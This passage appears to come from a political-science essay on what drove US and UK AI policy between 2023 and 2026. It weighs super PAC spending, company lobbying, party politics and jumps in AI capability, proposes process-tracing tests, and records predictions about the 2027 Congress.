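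Election results are weak evidence of how much AI super PACs influence races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent on competitive races supported losing candidates. Stan reports that most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost, which Public First called "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Gage adds that all eleven candidates targeted by two groups hostile to the AI industry lost. But many candidates lose in a landslide regardless of spending, and industry groups have accused safety groups of taking credit for victories that would have happened anyway. Researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without the advertising to measure its effect.

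### Company lobbying, party politics and jumps in capability

**Company lobbying** explains the form of government policy better than its direction. Voluntary testing in 2023 and voluntary audits in 2026 both spared companies binding rules. But in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all asked for more government oversight, and Trump refused. The companies are also too divided to count as a single cause. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found that their positions varied widely and diverged further after ChatGPT launched.

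A narrower version of the lobbying explanation attributes policy to advisers with access to the president. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names Huang and David Sacks as advisers on Trump's approach to AI, and Huang described the risks as overblown. Huang's departure from Nvidia provides a rough test of this explanation. He was no longer its chief executive by November 19, and Trump still opposed robust regulation. This suggests that Trump's position did not depend only on Huang's advice, though Trump may have kept opinions that Huang had helped to form.

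**Party politics** is the simplest explanation of the 2025 reversal, since Trump cancelled Biden's AI order along with dozens of others on unrelated subjects. It also helps explain 2026, when Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI and Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. It does not explain why Bannon and Abbott moved in the same direction, or why the issue became useful to politicians.

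**Visible jumps in AI capability** preceded both waves of concern. ChatGPT appeared a year before Bletchley, and the attack on Hugging Face came two months before the surge of September 2026. Yudkowsky had been warning about dangerous AI for two decades by 2023, but warnings had achieved little without visible progress. A jump in capability does not determine how a government responds, however. On the day Trump took office in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with America's best. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and his administration sped up. Someone still has to persuade officials that a new capability is a reason for caution rather than haste, and all four frameworks are about how people do this.

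### What process tracing could establish

Influence is hard to attribute when so many explanations predict the same decision. Three episodes are also too few to distinguish four frameworks and several rival explanations by counting the successes of each. Bengio is an adviser, an author of public appeals and a critic of AI companies, so even proof that he persuaded a minister would not show which role mattered. Much lobbying takes place in private. Advocates have reason to exaggerate their influence to donors, while officials prefer to say they made up their own minds. If advocates prevent a bad law, researchers may have nothing to observe.

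Political scientists use process tracing to study single cases of this kind. The researcher sets out the steps by which a proposed cause would have led to the decision, then looks for the traces each step should have left. A "hoop test" can eliminate an explanation but not prove it. For example, experts cannot have persuaded a minister who made the decision before meeting them, but an earlier meeting would not prove that they persuaded the minister. A "smoking gun" can come close to proving an explanation, but its absence proves little. An example would be a memo in which an official drops an option and cites an expert's objection.

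| Question | Evidence to look for | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did the taskforce's experts turn the 2023 summit towards catastrophic risk? | Drafts of the agenda from before and after Hogarth's appointment | If the first drafts already had this focus, the taskforce did not introduce it |
| Did rivalry with China cause the revocation of January 2025? | Memos from Trump's transition team | If China appears only in later speeches, it was more likely a justification than a cause |
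| Why did Trump announce a task force in October 2026? | Who proposed it, when, and with what reasons | If a full draft existed before September, the surge of concern did not produce the idea |

Most of these documents will stay closed for years. Britain normally releases government papers after 20 years, and the public can start requesting an American president's records five years after the president leaves office. Until then researchers have to rely on interviews, leaks and freedom of information requests. Interviews soon after a decision are valuable because memories fade and people adjust their stories to fit the outcome. Even a complete archive could show that an expert's memo changed Sunak's agenda, but not that experts usually have this effect.

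Writing down predictions before a decision is an easier way to guard against hindsight, and the new Congress offers a chance to do so. Hashim, whose publication gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, expects that in the first months of 2027 Congress will pass tough safety standards and require the most powerful models to be tested and approved. If Democrats end up with 56 senators, they will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and eleven for the Senate to override a veto.

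Haas's theory predicts that testing requirements will survive negotiation more easily than a requirement for government approval, because experts agree more about testing. The advocacy coalition framework predicts that the division of power between Congress and the president will lead to a compromise that leaves developers mostly free, or to no law at all. Movement theory predicts that legislators will act sooner on data centres and children than on future models. Advocacy network theory predicts that foreign campaigns will make little difference to the text of any law. If Trump signs a law requiring approval of new models while relations with China are as tense as they are now, Kalish's explanation will need revision as well.
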